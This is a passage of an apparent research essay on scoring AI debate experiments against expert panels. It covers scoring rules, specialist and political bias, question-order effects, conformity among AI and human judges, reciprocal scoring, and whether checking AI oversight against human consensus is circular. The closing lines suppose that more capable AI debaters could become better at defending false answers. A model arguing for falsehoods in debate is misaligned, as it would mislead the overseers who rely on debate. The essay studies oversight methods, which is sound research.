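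Larger panels also don't fix a bad question or a gap in knowledge that the members share. If the Adelaide examiners had kept the question about the lung scan, candidates could have earned up to 0.87 of a mark for an answer the examiners considered unacceptable. Their test was designed for uncertainty, so they dropped questions with unanimous answers. But they also dropped the lung scan question and every other question on which the panel's answers had two separate peaks or no clear peak, which excluded the widest disagreements.

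### The case against partial credit

Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage (2013), in *Threats to validity in the use and interpretation of script concordance test*, concluded that examiners should not use this scoring method, arguing that it makes the answer key logically inconsistent. The question about the lung scan, for example, would have rewarded candidates equally for saying that the scan became more useful and for saying that it became less useful. Deschênes and colleagues report a related complaint from other critics that if every panel member answers "strengthened", a candidate who answers "extremely strengthened" gets zero, the same as one who answers "extremely weakened".

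Lineberry and colleagues also objected to the evidence that the scores were reliable. Most studies relied on Cronbach's alpha, which measures whether candidates who do well on some questions also do well on others. (It is not the same as Krippendorff's alpha.) These studies generally did not test whether a different panel would have produced different scores, or whether the same members would give the same answers a month later. Both matter for an AI debate experiment, and a researcher could test them by recruiting two panels and polling each twice.

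The most damaging finding by Lineberry and colleagues was that candidates could score well without using the information in the questions. Panel members tend to choose the ends of the scale less often, so extreme answers earn less on average. Suppose six members choose +1, three choose 0 and one chooses +2. A candidate who sees that the new fact supports the hypothesis but answers +2 gets 0.17, while one who ignores the fact and answers 0 gets 0.5. In the test they reanalysed, someone who answered 0 to every question would have outscored most of the real candidates.

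Lubarsky, Gagnon and Charlin (2013), the last of whom helped to develop the test, replied in *Scoring the Script Concordance Test* that this was "not a black and white issue". Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage (2014) answered in a letter, *Script concordance tests*, that strong conclusions about candidates require stronger evidence. The reanalysed test had only eight panel members. On tests with larger panels, a candidate who answers 0 to every question scores below average but well above random guessing, so the weakness remains but is smaller than it first appeared. Examiners can reduce it by including fewer questions for which 0 is the most popular answer.

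Researchers still score answers against expert panels. In *Pain Management in Older Adults*, 13 geriatricians who had not helped write the questions supplied the answer key. The researchers state that the scores reflect agreement with expert opinion, not with an external standard.

A debate experiment with partial credit would have the same weakness whenever one answer is a compromise. A judge who recommended a trial of every policy would earn half a mark on the congestion charge without reading the debate. Researchers should calculate what that strategy would score over all their questions and compare the judge's score with it.

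### Language models on the test

In 2025, Liam McCoy and colleagues published a benchmark of 750 script concordance questions from ten datasets. They compared ten language models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 senior physicians. According to PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, OpenAI's o3 scored highest at 67.8%, followed by GPT-4o at 63.9%. The models matched or beat the students on several tests but fell short of senior residents and physicians. An early version of the study, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, found that o1-preview, which reasons at length before answering, scored lower than GPT-4o (58.5% against 63.6%). Newer models have since replaced all of these.

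*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) reports that the models chose +2 and −2 too often and 0 too rarely. McCoy and colleagues interpret this as overconfidence. Lineberry and colleagues' criticism suggests another explanation, that the scoring rule penalises anyone who uses the ends of the scale, even if they judge the direction correctly. Both could be true. The Gateway's *Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds* reports that 30% of the questions contained irrelevant details, and that the models treated these as important about 90% of the time. A preference for the ends of the scale would not explain that mistake. Researchers could separate the two effects by rescoring the answers with only three categories, "weaker", "no effect" and "stronger".

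Some educators have also tried using language models as the panel. In *Teaching Clinical Reasoning in Health Care Professions Learners*, ChatGPT wrote a 32-question test, six models acted as simulated experts, and 25 medical students took the test. If such models overuse the ends of the scale, candidates who do the same will score higher against their answer key.

### How often experts have a clear majority

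The choice of rule matters because experts agree more on some questions than on others. The University of Chicago's Booth School of Business regularly polls a panel of leading economists, whose answers Sapienza and Zingales compared with the public's. Roger Gordon and Gordon Dahl analysed the panel's early results in *Views among Economists* (2013) and found broad consensus, particularly on questions with a large research literature. But a 70% rule would keep the question about whether the 2009 stimulus had lowered unemployment (92% agreed) and drop the one about whether it was worth the cost (53%).

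Philosophers are more divided. For the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, David Bourget and David Chalmers asked 1,785 of them which positions they accepted or leaned towards. The table shows five of the questions on ethics. Many respondents chose none of the listed positions, for instance because they were undecided or found the question unclear, so the last column counts only those who chose one.

| Question | Listed positions | Leader's share of those choosing one |
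|---|---|---|
| Abortion in the first trimester | Permissible 82%, impermissible 13% | 86% |
| Capital punishment | Impermissible 75%, permissible 18% | 81% |
| Diverting a runaway trolley to kill one person instead of five | Divert 63%, don't divert 13% | 83% |
| Pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley | Don't push 56%, push 22% | 72% |
| Eating animals and animal products | Eat both 48%, vegetarian 27%, vegan 18% | 52% |

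If the researchers count every respondent, a 70% rule keeps only the questions about abortion and capital punishment. If they leave out people who chose no listed position, it keeps all but the question about eating animals. They should decide how to treat undecided members before they see the answers. A consensus rule removes the questions that the chosen panel disagrees on, which may not include every question that divides the public. On abortion, for example, the experts largely agreed, although the public is deeply divided.

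Dropping the questions that split a panel can erase the effect a researcher is looking for. Suppose a panel has a clear majority on 60 questions out of 100 and is split on the other 40. Debate and consultancy both match the majority on 85% of the clear questions, but on the split ones debate matches it on 65% and consultancy on 45%. Over all 100 questions, debate leads by 77% to 69%. If the researchers keep only the clear questions, the two methods tie at 85%, and the researchers would conclude that debate makes no difference.

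### Reporting agreement by degree of consensus

If split questions are included in a single overall score, a match on a question that divided the panel 6–3–1 counts as much as a match on a unanimous one. It is better to keep all the questions and report scores separately by how closely the panel agreed. In this invented example, two debate procedures match the majority of a ten-member panel equally often overall.

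| Members who chose the most popular answer | Questions | Procedure A | Procedure B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 or 10 | 40 | 95% | 85% |
| 7 or 8 | 35 | 80% | 80% |
| 6 or fewer | 25 | 40% | 56% |
| All questions | 100 | 76% | 76% |

Procedure B reaches more verdicts that nearly the whole panel rejects, but makes up for them by agreeing with the majority more often on questions where that majority could easily have gone the other way. Most researchers would prefer Procedure A, although even a unanimous panel can be wrong. The most divided group has only 25 questions, so each score there has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, and the difference between 40% and 56% could be due to chance.

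In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners and 26 language models marked essays from the Thai bar exam. On 12 uncontested items, the average mark from every examiner and every model fell between 5.5 and 6.3. On the contested items, one examiner gave marks of 1 to 2 and the other two gave 6 to 8. Twenty-two of the models leaned towards the two more generous examiners, three fell in between, and only one came close to the strict examiner. Averaging the three examiners' marks would hide this disagreement and give about 5, a mark none of them gave. If these models judged debates and the two generous examiners set the reference marks, the models would seem reliable even on the essays that divided the experts.

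Researchers can only report disagreement if enough members answer each question. Redwood Research's LMCA benchmark, a set of rated philosophical arguments like Cooper and colleagues', has 2,140 expert ratings of 1,461 arguments, according to Epoch AI, so more than half of the arguments have only one rating, too few to show disagreement. From about 50 arguments with four to six independent ratings, the developers estimate that even an excellent model's ratings would correlate at only about 0.85 with the experts' average. A debate experiment could likewise assign a few members to most questions and a large panel to a random sample.

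The researchers should also publish the number of votes for each answer and the members' reasons. A reader who agrees with the three members who wanted a trial of the congestion charge could then rescore the verdicts and see whether debate still scores higher.

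## Biases in panels

Panel members can agree closely and all be wrong in the same direction. Recruiting more members reduces random error but not this shared bias.

Suppose citizens would accept the congestion charge if it cut traffic by at least 10%, and it would actually cut traffic by 8%. Each specialist's estimate misses the truth by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 6 points. The standard error of the average is then 2 points for nine specialists and 0.6 for 100. Now suppose every specialist also overestimates the effect by 5 points, because most published studies come from cities where the charge worked well enough to be kept. The expected average is then 13%, whatever the panel's size. A panel of nine would land below 10% by chance, and so give the right answer, about 7% of the time, while a panel of 100 would almost never do so.

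### Doctors who rate their own procedures

Much of the evidence on how a panel's membership affects its answers comes from medicine. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, and the University of California, Los Angeles developed the "appropriateness method" to find out whether doctors perform a procedure too often or too rarely. A panel of doctors, typically nine, rates many clinical scenarios from 1 to 9 by how the procedure's benefits compare with its risks. Researchers then check patients' records against the ratings, using them as a proxy answer key for other doctors' decisions.

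Herrin, Etchason and colleagues (1997), in *Effect of Panel Composition on Physician Ratings of Appropriateness*, compared the ratings of three vascular surgeons and six other doctors on one such panel, which had rated surgery for abdominal aortic aneurysm, a dangerous swelling of the body's main artery. Across 782 scenarios, the surgeons' average rating was 5.1, just above the midpoint of the scale, and the other doctors' was 4.5, just below it. The panel also rated whether surgery was necessary in 221 scenarios, and there the averages were 6.8 and 5.8. If the panel had contained six surgeons and three other doctors, and each group had rated the same way, the overall average for necessity would have risen from 6.1 to 6.5. The panel's ratings differed markedly from the recommendations of the vascular surgeons' own societies, and Herrin and colleagues attribute this to the split between the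 surgeons and the other doctors.

Specialists also seem to prefer the procedures they perform themselves. In *Effect of Specialty and Nationality on Panel Judgments* (Bernstein, Lazaro and colleagues, 2001), 13 heart surgeons and cardiologists from five European countries rated 842 scenarios for two treatments of blocked heart arteries on a nine-point scale. The treatments were bypass surgery, which surgeons perform, and angioplasty, in which a cardiologist widens the artery with a balloon. For patients with chronic stable angina, the surgeons rated bypass surgery 0.59 points higher than the cardiologists did and angioplasty 1.22 points lower, a combined difference of 1.8 points in favor of bypass surgery. Nationality affected the ratings much less than specialty did.

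*A systematic review of factors affecting the judgments produced by formal consensus* (Hutchings and Raine, 2006) found the same tendency across the wider literature, which included 22 studies of differences between individual panel members and 30 comparisons of whole groups. Doctors who perform a procedure tend to rate it as more appropriate than doctors who don't. People whose work is subject to a performance standard are more critical of it than other people are. The review found little general evidence on how characteristics other than specialty affect judgments.

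None of this shows which group was right. Surgeons may favour surgery because it is their living, or because they have seen results that other doctors haven't, and doctors who lose faith in an operation may stop performing it. Employers' interests seem to matter too. Ayanian, Landrum and Normand (1998) asked 1,058 doctors in five American states when a patient should have coronary angiography, an X-ray of the heart's arteries, after a heart attack. For uncomplicated cases, doctors at hospitals that offered angioplasty and bypass surgery rated angiography as more appropriate than doctors elsewhere did. Doctors employed by health maintenance organisations, which both insure and treat patients and so have a reason to limit costs, rated it as less appropriate.

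A panel on congestion charges would have similar problems, because the engineers who design charging schemes know the most about them and have the most to gain from new ones. Bernstein and colleagues recommend panels that mix specialties, as do Hutchings and Raine. Here that would mean adding engineers and economists who have never worked on such a scheme. A mixed panel's average answer still depends on how many people the organiser invites from each group, so researchers should publish each group's answers separately.

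### Whether a second panel gives the same answers

Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues (1998), in *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse*, ran the appropriateness method three times each for hysterectomy and coronary revascularisation (angioplasty and bypass surgery). For each procedure, they drew three panels of nine by stratified random sampling from a list of experts nominated by the specialist societies. The three panels for each procedure rated the same scenarios without contact with one another.

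| Judgement | Agreement between panels | Three-way kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Revascularisation is inappropriate | 94% to 96% | 0.52 |
| Revascularisation is necessary | 92% to 93% | 0.83 |
| Hysterectomy is inappropriate | 70% to 88% | 0.51 |

The first row has the highest raw agreement but a much lower kappa than the second, probably because the panels rated few scenarios inappropriate. By a rough calculation from these figures, each panel rated only 5% or 6% of the revascularisation scenarios inappropriate, and any two panels had little more than half of those in common.

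These differences mattered when Shekelle and colleagues applied each panel's ratings to real patients. The share of procedures classed as inappropriate varied by 100% between panels, so one panel's share was presumably double another's. The share classed as necessary varied by only 20%. The researchers concluded that the ratings could help compare groups of patients but should not by themselves direct an individual patient's care. Lawson, Gibbons and colleagues (2012), including Shekelle, later judged the method favourably for assessing the overuse and underuse of surgery in *The appropriateness method has acceptable reliability and validity*.

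A specialist panel could likewise be reliable enough to compare debate with consultancy over hundreds of questions, but too unreliable to show that any particular verdict was wrong. The three panels also came from the same list of nominees. If the nominees as a group favored surgery too much, all three panels would have shared that bias, and their agreement would not have revealed it.

### The order and wording of questions

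The way a researcher presents a question can also bias the answers. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, gave pairs of moral dilemmas to professional philosophers, other academics and non-academics, varying which dilemma came first. One pair contrasted diverting a runaway trolley towards one person with pushing someone in front of it. Among the philosophers, 54% rated the two acts as morally equal when the diversion came first, compared with 73% when the push came first. The shift was about as large among other academics (55% to 71%) and non-academics (53% to 68%).

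After condemning the push, people often rate the diversion lower to be consistent, but they seldom accept the push after accepting the diversion. This is probably because they have firmer views about pushing than about diverting.

The philosophers then judged the doctrine of double effect, a central principle of ethics which holds that using a person's death as a means of saving others is worse than causing it as a side effect. Of those who had read the diversion first, 62% supported the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who had read the push first. Whether the doctrine counted as correct in an answer key based on majority vote would therefore have depended on the order of two earlier questions.

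The 2015 follow-up did not reproduce the order effect on the doctrine, but it did reproduce the effect on the dilemmas. Philosophers' support for the doctrine was 59% in one order and 62% in the other. In a new version of the dilemma, a lever drops the victim through a trapdoor into the trolley's path, so nobody has to push. Among all participants, 46% rated the drop and the diversion as equal when the diversion came first, and 70% did when it came second. Instructions to reflect roughly doubled the time people took but did not reduce the effect. Across the two trolley pairs, equal ratings shifted from 26% to 56% among philosophers who specialised in ethics and from 42% to 52% among other philosophers, though the difference between these groups could be due to chance.

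Wording had a larger effect still. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's disease problem and a similar one about a nuclear accident, 32% of the philosophers preferred the riskier rescue programme when they read how many people would be saved, and 79% when they read how many would die. The figures for other academics were 43% and 83%. This difference could be defended if people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the safer programme better than intended. The researchers doubt this because the preference weakened when people read a second scenario with the opposite wording, even though the phrases could have meant the same thing there.

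Rini, in *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, finds the first study's results puzzling for a different reason. Philosophers have taught and written about the trolley problem for years, so most should have reported the view they already held, whatever the order. She suspects that the philosophers who shifted had no settled view. If so, they were not giving what Rawls called considered judgements, and their answers are little evidence about the judgements philosophers rely on in their work. In the 2015 study, about 40% of the philosophers said they had held a stable opinion on these issues beforehand, and the order effect was no smaller among them. Rini has replied that people may not want to call a professional opinion unstable, so these self-reports are weak evidence.

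Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood also objected that it can be reasonable to judge a second case differently because of something learned from the first. This objection works well for people new to the problem, but it is harder to see what a specialist in ethics would learn from reading the trolley case again.

A shift from 54% to 73% requires only about a fifth of philosophers to answer differently, so most may have been unaffected. But a shift of that size is enough to reverse many majority votes, and researchers cannot easily guess which questions are vulnerable. An earlier study found that philosophers judge an act differently when they imagine performing it themselves, but Horvath and Wiegmann found no significant effect of this kind in philosophers or laypeople. They conclude that only testing can show which irrelevant details sway philosophers less than laypeople.

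### Economists' politics

Political leaning is harder to test because researchers cannot assign it at random. Victor Fuchs, Alan Krueger and James Poterba surveyed specialists in labour and public economics at 40 leading American research universities for *Economists' Views about Parameters, Values, and Policies* (1998). The economists gave their opinions of policy proposals, their best estimates of the relevant economic quantities, their values on questions such as redistribution, and their party. Their policy positions were more closely related to their values than to their estimates or their party. Two economists who expect a tax to have the same effects can therefore vote differently on it, and a panel's majority partly reflects its members' values.

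Economists' estimates may also lean politically. In *Political Language in Economics* (2024), Zubin Jelveh, Bruce Kogut and Suresh Naidu trained a program to predict economists' politics from phrases in their papers, using economists whose political activity was on record. Published estimates tended to support the policies that the author's political side prefers. The implied ideal tax rate on top incomes falls from 84% using the most left-wing author's estimate to 58% using the most right-wing author's. This is a correlation, and some economists' research may have shaped their politics.

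In *Who Said or What Said?* (2023), Mohsen Javdani and Ha-Joon Chang asked 2,425 economists in 19 countries to rate their agreement with statements by prominent economists. They randomly varied whether each statement carried a mainstream name, a less mainstream one or none. Agreement was about 7% lower on average when the same statement carried the less mainstream name, and the size of the drop depended strongly on the participant's own politics. Yet 82% of participants said that only the content of a statement should count.

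These effects can be present even when panel members largely agree. Gordon and Dahl found broad consensus on the University of Chicago's panel of economists. In 2016, Tod Van Gunten, John Levi Martin and Misha Teplitskiy reanalysed the panel's answers and found an underlying ideological dimension related to the members' political party.

Researchers can check how much an answer key depends on politics by reweighting the votes. Suppose 80% of a panel lean left, and 70% of those members and 30% of the others support the congestion charge. The charge wins with 62% of the vote, but the vote is tied if each side counts equally. Equal weights are not necessarily fairer, because one side may understand the evidence better, but the comparison shows that the answer depends on who was invited to the panel.

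### Giving way to the majority

Discussion can add a bias that no panel member had beforehand. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people said which of three lines matched a fourth after several accomplices of the experimenter had given the same wrong answer. They repeated the wrong answer on about a third of these trials, although people working alone almost never made the mistake. Members of a reference panel face harder questions, on which deferring to others is more reasonable and more difficult to detect.

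Carro and colleagues (2026) measured which members of a group yield to which others. Each group was three or seven AI models judging a debate, so any lesson for reference panels is by analogy. Prompts gave some members a true general belief about the subject and the rest a false one, with one more member in the majority than in the minority. The judges read the debate, answered, discussed it for three rounds and answered again. Uniform groups were all copies of Claude Sonnet 4, while members of diverse groups were drawn from five different models and each given a demographic profile.

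In uniform groups of three, judges who were in the minority after the debate changed their answer during discussion 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for judges in the majority. When the group had to reach a consensus, the minority changed their answer 53.8% of the time and the majority 5.1%. Average accuracy didn't reveal this pressure to conform. It hardly changed during discussion in the groups that didn't need a consensus, because judges with true beliefs lost about as much accuracy (from 97.1% to 84.7%) as judges with false beliefs gained (from 3.9% to 15.3%).

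The table shows how often a minority judge switched to the majority's answer, in the groups that did not have to agree.

| Group | Minority was right and gave up its answer | Minority was wrong and corrected itself |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 3 judges | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Uniform, 7 judges | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Diverse, 3 judges | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Diverse, 7 judges | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In uniform groups, a correct minority was more likely to give way than a mistaken one, even though correct minorities tended to be more confident. In diverse groups, a correct minority was less likely to give way than a mistaken one, but the difference between the two kinds of group was statistically significant only with seven judges. Discussion raised the accuracy of diverse groups of seven from 58.3% to 64.3%. The researchers varied the mixture of models and the demographic profiles together, so they cannot tell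 which made the difference.

People may behave differently from the AI judges. In the same study, small groups of people discussed a debate for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator, and their accuracy barely changed (63.0% before and 62.2% after). Unlike the AI judges, they had no implanted beliefs to defend. A panel that spends a weekend or several weeks together also has far more time both to correct mistakes and to settle into a shared view. Emery Cooper's raters were told not to change a score merely because others disagreed, but nobody measured how well they followed this instruction.

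### Why bias matters more in AI debate

In the medical studies, a biased panel usually distorts all the comparisons in a similar way. If surgeons rate too many operations as justified, every hospital's record looks better than it should, but the hospitals' ranking may not change. No one who produced the patients' records was trying to imitate the panel.

AI debaters and judges, by contrast, learned from human writing, including the papers, textbooks and newspaper columns of the kinds of people who sit on panels. If published studies of congestion charges are too optimistic, specialists and models can both pick up that optimism from them. A judge that shares the specialists' bias will then score higher than one that corrects for it. As earlier calculations showed, such shared errors can put a worse procedure ahead of a perfect one.

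An AI judge is more likely to share some of these four biases than others. It doesn't profit from operations, though it may have learned to trust people who do. It could easily pick up economists' political assumptions from their papers. If the panel and the debaters receive the same badly worded question, the wording could push both in the same direction. Conformity within a panel is less likely to affect the judge directly, but it can make the most familiar opinion unanimous, and that may well be the opinion that appeared most often in the judge's training data.

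Researchers can test for some biases that the panel and the judge share, even without knowing the right answers. They could describe a policy to half the panel in terms of jobs saved and to the other half in terms of jobs lost, then run a separate debate using each description. If the wording shifts the panel's and the judge's answers in the same direction, they share that bias. This works only for details that everyone agrees should make no difference, which leaves out most political assumptions.

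### What the remedies can fix

A second panel shows how much the answers depend on the particular people chosen. Researchers can save money by giving it only a random sample of the questions. But to detect professional bias, they need to draw the second panel from a different professional group, because two panels of vascular surgeons might agree perfectly about aneurysms and both be too ready to operate.

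Another cheap check is to survey a larger group of other people in the field. Ayanian and colleagues found that the median answer from 1,058 doctors was within one point of a nine-member expert panel's median on 17 of 20 questions. The comparison also showed that the panel rated the examination as less appropriate for older patients while the surveyed doctors did not, a difference the panel could not have noticed by itself. Someone would still have to work out whether the experts knew more about the risks of age or were prejudiced against old people.

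Collecting private answers before discussion takes almost no effort and preserves the opinion of anyone who later gives way, but it doesn't remove the biases members bring. Discussion can correct misreadings and spread evidence, so researchers should keep the answers from both before and after it and check whether debate scores differently against the two sets. They should also avoid forcing a panel to agree. In Carro and colleagues' uniform groups of three AI judges, forced consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%, and most of the loss came in groups whose majority had been right. Among the human judges, a vote weighted by confidence was the most accurate method.

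Giving each member the questions in a different random order turns an order effect into something closer to random error, which a larger panel reduces, but it does not make anyone's judgement steadier. In the trapdoor example, about 58% of a panel divided equally between the two orders would favour treating the acts as equal, even though the two halves would have opposite majorities. Researchers should therefore report the results for each order and treat a question as unresolved if the majority changes between them. They should do the same for wording, where they can also show every member both versions, since people in the 2015 study moved closer to an even split when they saw the opposite wording second.

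The organiser should also hide from the panel which answer an AI system favoured. A panel member who knows that a leading model supports the congestion charge might defer to it, which would raise the agreement score without making the judge or the panel more accurate. Another member might turn against the charge out of distrust. Javdani and Chang's results suggest that experts could be influenced this way even if they believed they were ignoring the model's view. The simplest protection is to collect the panel's answers before running the debates and to keep any AI-written summary of the question from its members. This is easy during a supervised meeting, but if members read at home for several weeks, some will probably ask an AI model about the question, so the organiser should at least ask them to record when they do.

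## Is it circular to check AI oversight against human consensus?

Most remedies for a biased panel involve asking more people. A critic can object that this only checks human judgement against itself, which would make it circular to score AI debate by a panel. The objection has four premises:

1. Researchers want AI debate for questions on which unaided human judgement is unreliable.
2. A reference panel's answers are human judgement.
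3. Agreement with the panel supports debate only if the panel is reliable on those questions.
4. Nothing independent of human judgement shows that the panel is reliable on them.

If all four are true, a high agreement score gives no reason to trust debate on the questions it is meant for.

### Testing the premises

The first premise covers two uses of debate. A city councillor with one evening to study the congestion charge might misjudge it, while a panel with several weeks would not. If a debate leads the councillor to the panel's answer in an hour, it has saved a lot of work, and using the panel to check the debate is not circular. But researchers also want to use debate for questions that no panel can answer reliably. Bowman and colleagues hope eventually to supervise AI systems even where they "outperform our best experts". The objection is much stronger against this second use.

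The second premise is true, but a panel's judgement is not "unaided" in the way a hurried judge's is. On the 38 questions from the 2022 forecasting tournament that now have answers, educated members of the public did far worse than the participants. The Forecasting Research Institute compares the gap to the one between an average performer and someone in the bottom 3%. Some of that gap reflects who took part, not how long they spent. Yet the participants, both specialists and superforecasters, underestimated AI progress. So a panel can be much more accurate than a judge and still be wrong. Comparing a judge with such a panel can reveal that the judge is poor, but not whether a good judge has become more accurate than the panel.

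The third premise is too strong, because agreement can provide more or less evidence. Suppose the verdicts and the panel are each right on 80% of yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, a verdict that matches the panel is right 94% of the time. If the verdicts repeat half of the panel's mistakes, the figure falls to 88%. If both make exactly the same mistakes, it is 80%, the same as for an unchecked verdict. A panel that is right only 70% of the time but errs independently would raise it to 90%, so independence can matter more than reliability.

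The fourth premise holds for some questions and not others. Traffic counts can show whether transport engineers forecast well without relying on the engineers' opinion of themselves, but they can't show whether a panel is right that faster buses justify the burden on a cleaner who has to drive. Some factual questions fall in between because nobody can check the answers in time, such as what would have happened under a different policy. Forecasting researchers have tried using one skilled group as the standard for another on such questions.

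### Paying forecasters to predict one another

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) divide skilled forecasters into two teams that have no contact. Each forecaster earns more the closer their forecast is to the other team's median. Since they can't see that median, their best strategy is to work out what a careful forecaster would conclude, and that conclusion should match their own best estimate of the truth.

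The plan can fail if people expect each other to be lazy. In one of the paper's examples, three forecasters estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win only if all three give the same number. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Once all three expect the same number, none of them gains by giving a different one. The careful answer is the only stable one if everybody knows that at least one of them always does the modelling, and if they expect careful work to lead everyone to the same figure, though that figure can still be wrong.

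The mathematical model behind the method rules this out by assumption. Each forecaster receives independent information that is centred on the truth. They then choose the forecast *f* that makes the following penalty as small as possible:

α(*f* − truth)² + π(*f* − average of the others' forecasts)²

Here α is how much a forecaster cares about being right and π is the size of the prize. If everyone's information is centred on the truth, a forecaster's best guess of the truth is also their best guess of the others' average, so they report it honestly.

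Suppose all the published studies overstate how much a congestion charge cuts traffic. One forecaster has noticed and expects a cut of 8%, while the others will say 13%. That forecaster minimizes their penalty by reporting a weighted average of the two figures. If the prize matters to them three times as much as being right, they will report 11.75%. A bigger prize would move their answer closer to the others' mistaken 13%.

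Karger and colleagues tested the method on ten quantities that became known within weeks, including COVID-19 cases in India, the price of oil and the temperature in Sydney. In June 2021 they divided 1,284 people recruited online into three groups. The first group could win $100 for being close to the actual outcomes, the second for being close to the forecasts of a superforecaster panel, and the third by lottery. The table shows each group's typical error relative to the lottery group's average, so lower numbers are better.

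| Group | Error of the central forecast | Error across the whole range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Rewarded for matching the superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Rewarded for matching the outcome | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

People who tried to match the panel were about as accurate as people who tried to match reality, and only slightly less accurate when the researchers scored their whole range of forecasts. They don't seem to have guessed what the panel would say. Their median forecast for new cases in India was about 122,000, close to the 118,000 of the group rewarded for accuracy and far from the superforecasters' 75,000. The most likely explanation is that expecting a score from a credible panel made them take the question seriously. They spent a median of 44 minutes on the survey, compared with 37 in the lottery group.

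This experiment is good evidence that a panel can motivate honest work when no outcome is available. It is weaker evidence on whether a panel can serve as an answer key, because these superforecasters were the most accurate group and nobody tested what happens when the panel is badly wrong.

A second study came closer to doing so. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19, first as things stood and then if the government immediately adopted each of 11 policies or two bundles of them. The teams' rankings of the policies by lives saved in 2020 correlated at 0.83. Only the forecasts of total deaths could be compared with reality, and they were much too low for both 2020 and 2021. The pooled forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, against just under 379,000 reported. For 2021 it was about 110,000, and the country had already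 reported almost 317,000 by late September. The prizes depended on the other team's median, so forecasters were not penalized for underestimating deaths if the other team did the same.

The policy rankings could still be roughly right, since an error in total deaths may not change which policy saves the most lives. Karger and colleagues compared the rankings with later research, which also found that bans on large gatherings and contact tracing had relatively little effect. But the forecasters ranked a three-week stay-at-home order first among the single policies, and several later studies found weak evidence for such orders. The researchers note that the order in their study was stricter than most real ones. In a survey afterwards, 7 of 19 forecasters said they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief.

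Forecasters who are close to the consensus do tend to be more skilled on questions that resolve. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) sorts the known signs of a good forecaster into five kinds and ranks closeness to other forecasters second, behind a record of accuracy. Expertise ranks last. So premise four is too pessimistic about short-range factual questions, where researchers can check whether consensus tracks the truth. They could not check this on a question of value, and reciprocal scoring would reward a panel member with an unpopular moral view for hiding it.

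### An expectation that a proof overturned

A recent result in mathematics shows how long specialists can share a mistaken expectation. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and multiplying matrices is one of the most common operations in computing. The method taught in school takes about n³ multiplications to multiply two n-by-n matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes about n^2.81, and by 2024 others had reduced the exponent to about 2.371. The exponent can't go below 2, because any method must produce all n² entries of the result.

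*Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) recounts that many researchers expected the true exponent of matrix multiplication to be exactly 2. IFLScience called this the view of most experts in the field, but they had no proof. According to Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021), opinions came down to "a sense of how the world should be".

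On 2 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that a matrix multiplication exponent of 9/4 is achievable. Mathematicians soon found other proofs, and *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) gives an explicit method. On 24 November, OpenAI released a second AI-generated proof, which shows that no method can do better. If one could, it could be used to keep shrinking a certain kind of network, which checks whether all the words in a list are different, until the network was smaller than another theorem allows. The exponent is therefore exactly 9/4. There is a formal version of the result in Lean, a program that verifies each logical step.

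If researchers had asked a panel of complexity theorists in September 2026 whether the exponent was 2, most of them would probably have said yes. An answer key based on that vote would have penalised a judge who correctly rejected 2. The October proof might even have made the panel more confident, because the best known exponent had just moved about a third of the remaining distance towards 2.

One case, chosen because the experts were wrong, doesn't show how often experts are wrong. These experts also knew that they were guessing. But a yes-or-no answer key records a guess and a theorem in the same way, so researchers should ask panel members whether they are relying on a proof, on data or on a feeling about what is likely. They could then exclude questions where most of the panel relied on such a feeling, or at least report them separately.

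No proof like the November one can settle whether faster buses justify charging the cleaner $2,500 a year. Moral opinion can still change for good reasons. Many societies once accepted slavery, and almost everyone now regards that as a terrible mistake. But the change took generations of argument and struggle, and people who call it a mistake are still relying on human judgement.

The exponent of matrix multiplication has a definite value, even if it is extremely hard to find. The question about the cleaner, however, may have no right answer independent of what people would accept after thinking it through. If so, the circularity objection no longer applies in the same form, because the panel's considered view is then what the researcher wants to measure. The objection is strongest for someone who believes that questions of value have right answers independent of anyone's opinion, since that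 person needs evidence that the panel can find those answers and has only more opinions to go on.

### Whether success carries over to harder questions

Supporters of debate can respond to the charge of circularity without assuming that the panel is right about the hardest questions. They can test debate on questions where a panel is reliable, using judges who know much less than the panel, and see whether the judges reach the panel's answers. If they do, the same procedure may also help the best human judges on questions too hard for any panel. Sandwiching experiments rely on this reasoning. Bowman and colleagues want such research to determine whether any method of the type under study is good enough and, if not, how often it fails and how harmful its failures are likely to be.

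One way to look for this effect is to use judges at several levels of ability. In this invented example, three groups judge the same economic questions, and a panel of economists supplies the answer key.

| Judges | Agreement without debate | Agreement with debate |
|---|---|---|
| School pupils | 52% | 68% |
| Adults without training in economics | 60% | 74% |
| Economics graduates | 70% | 81% |

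Debate removes roughly a third of the disagreements in every group. If that pattern continued, debate should also help the economists themselves. But it might not continue, because the honest debater in these tests can draw on what economists have already published, and a harder question may have no such literature. By the time debate is used on such questions, the debaters may also be more capable, and so better at defending a false answer.

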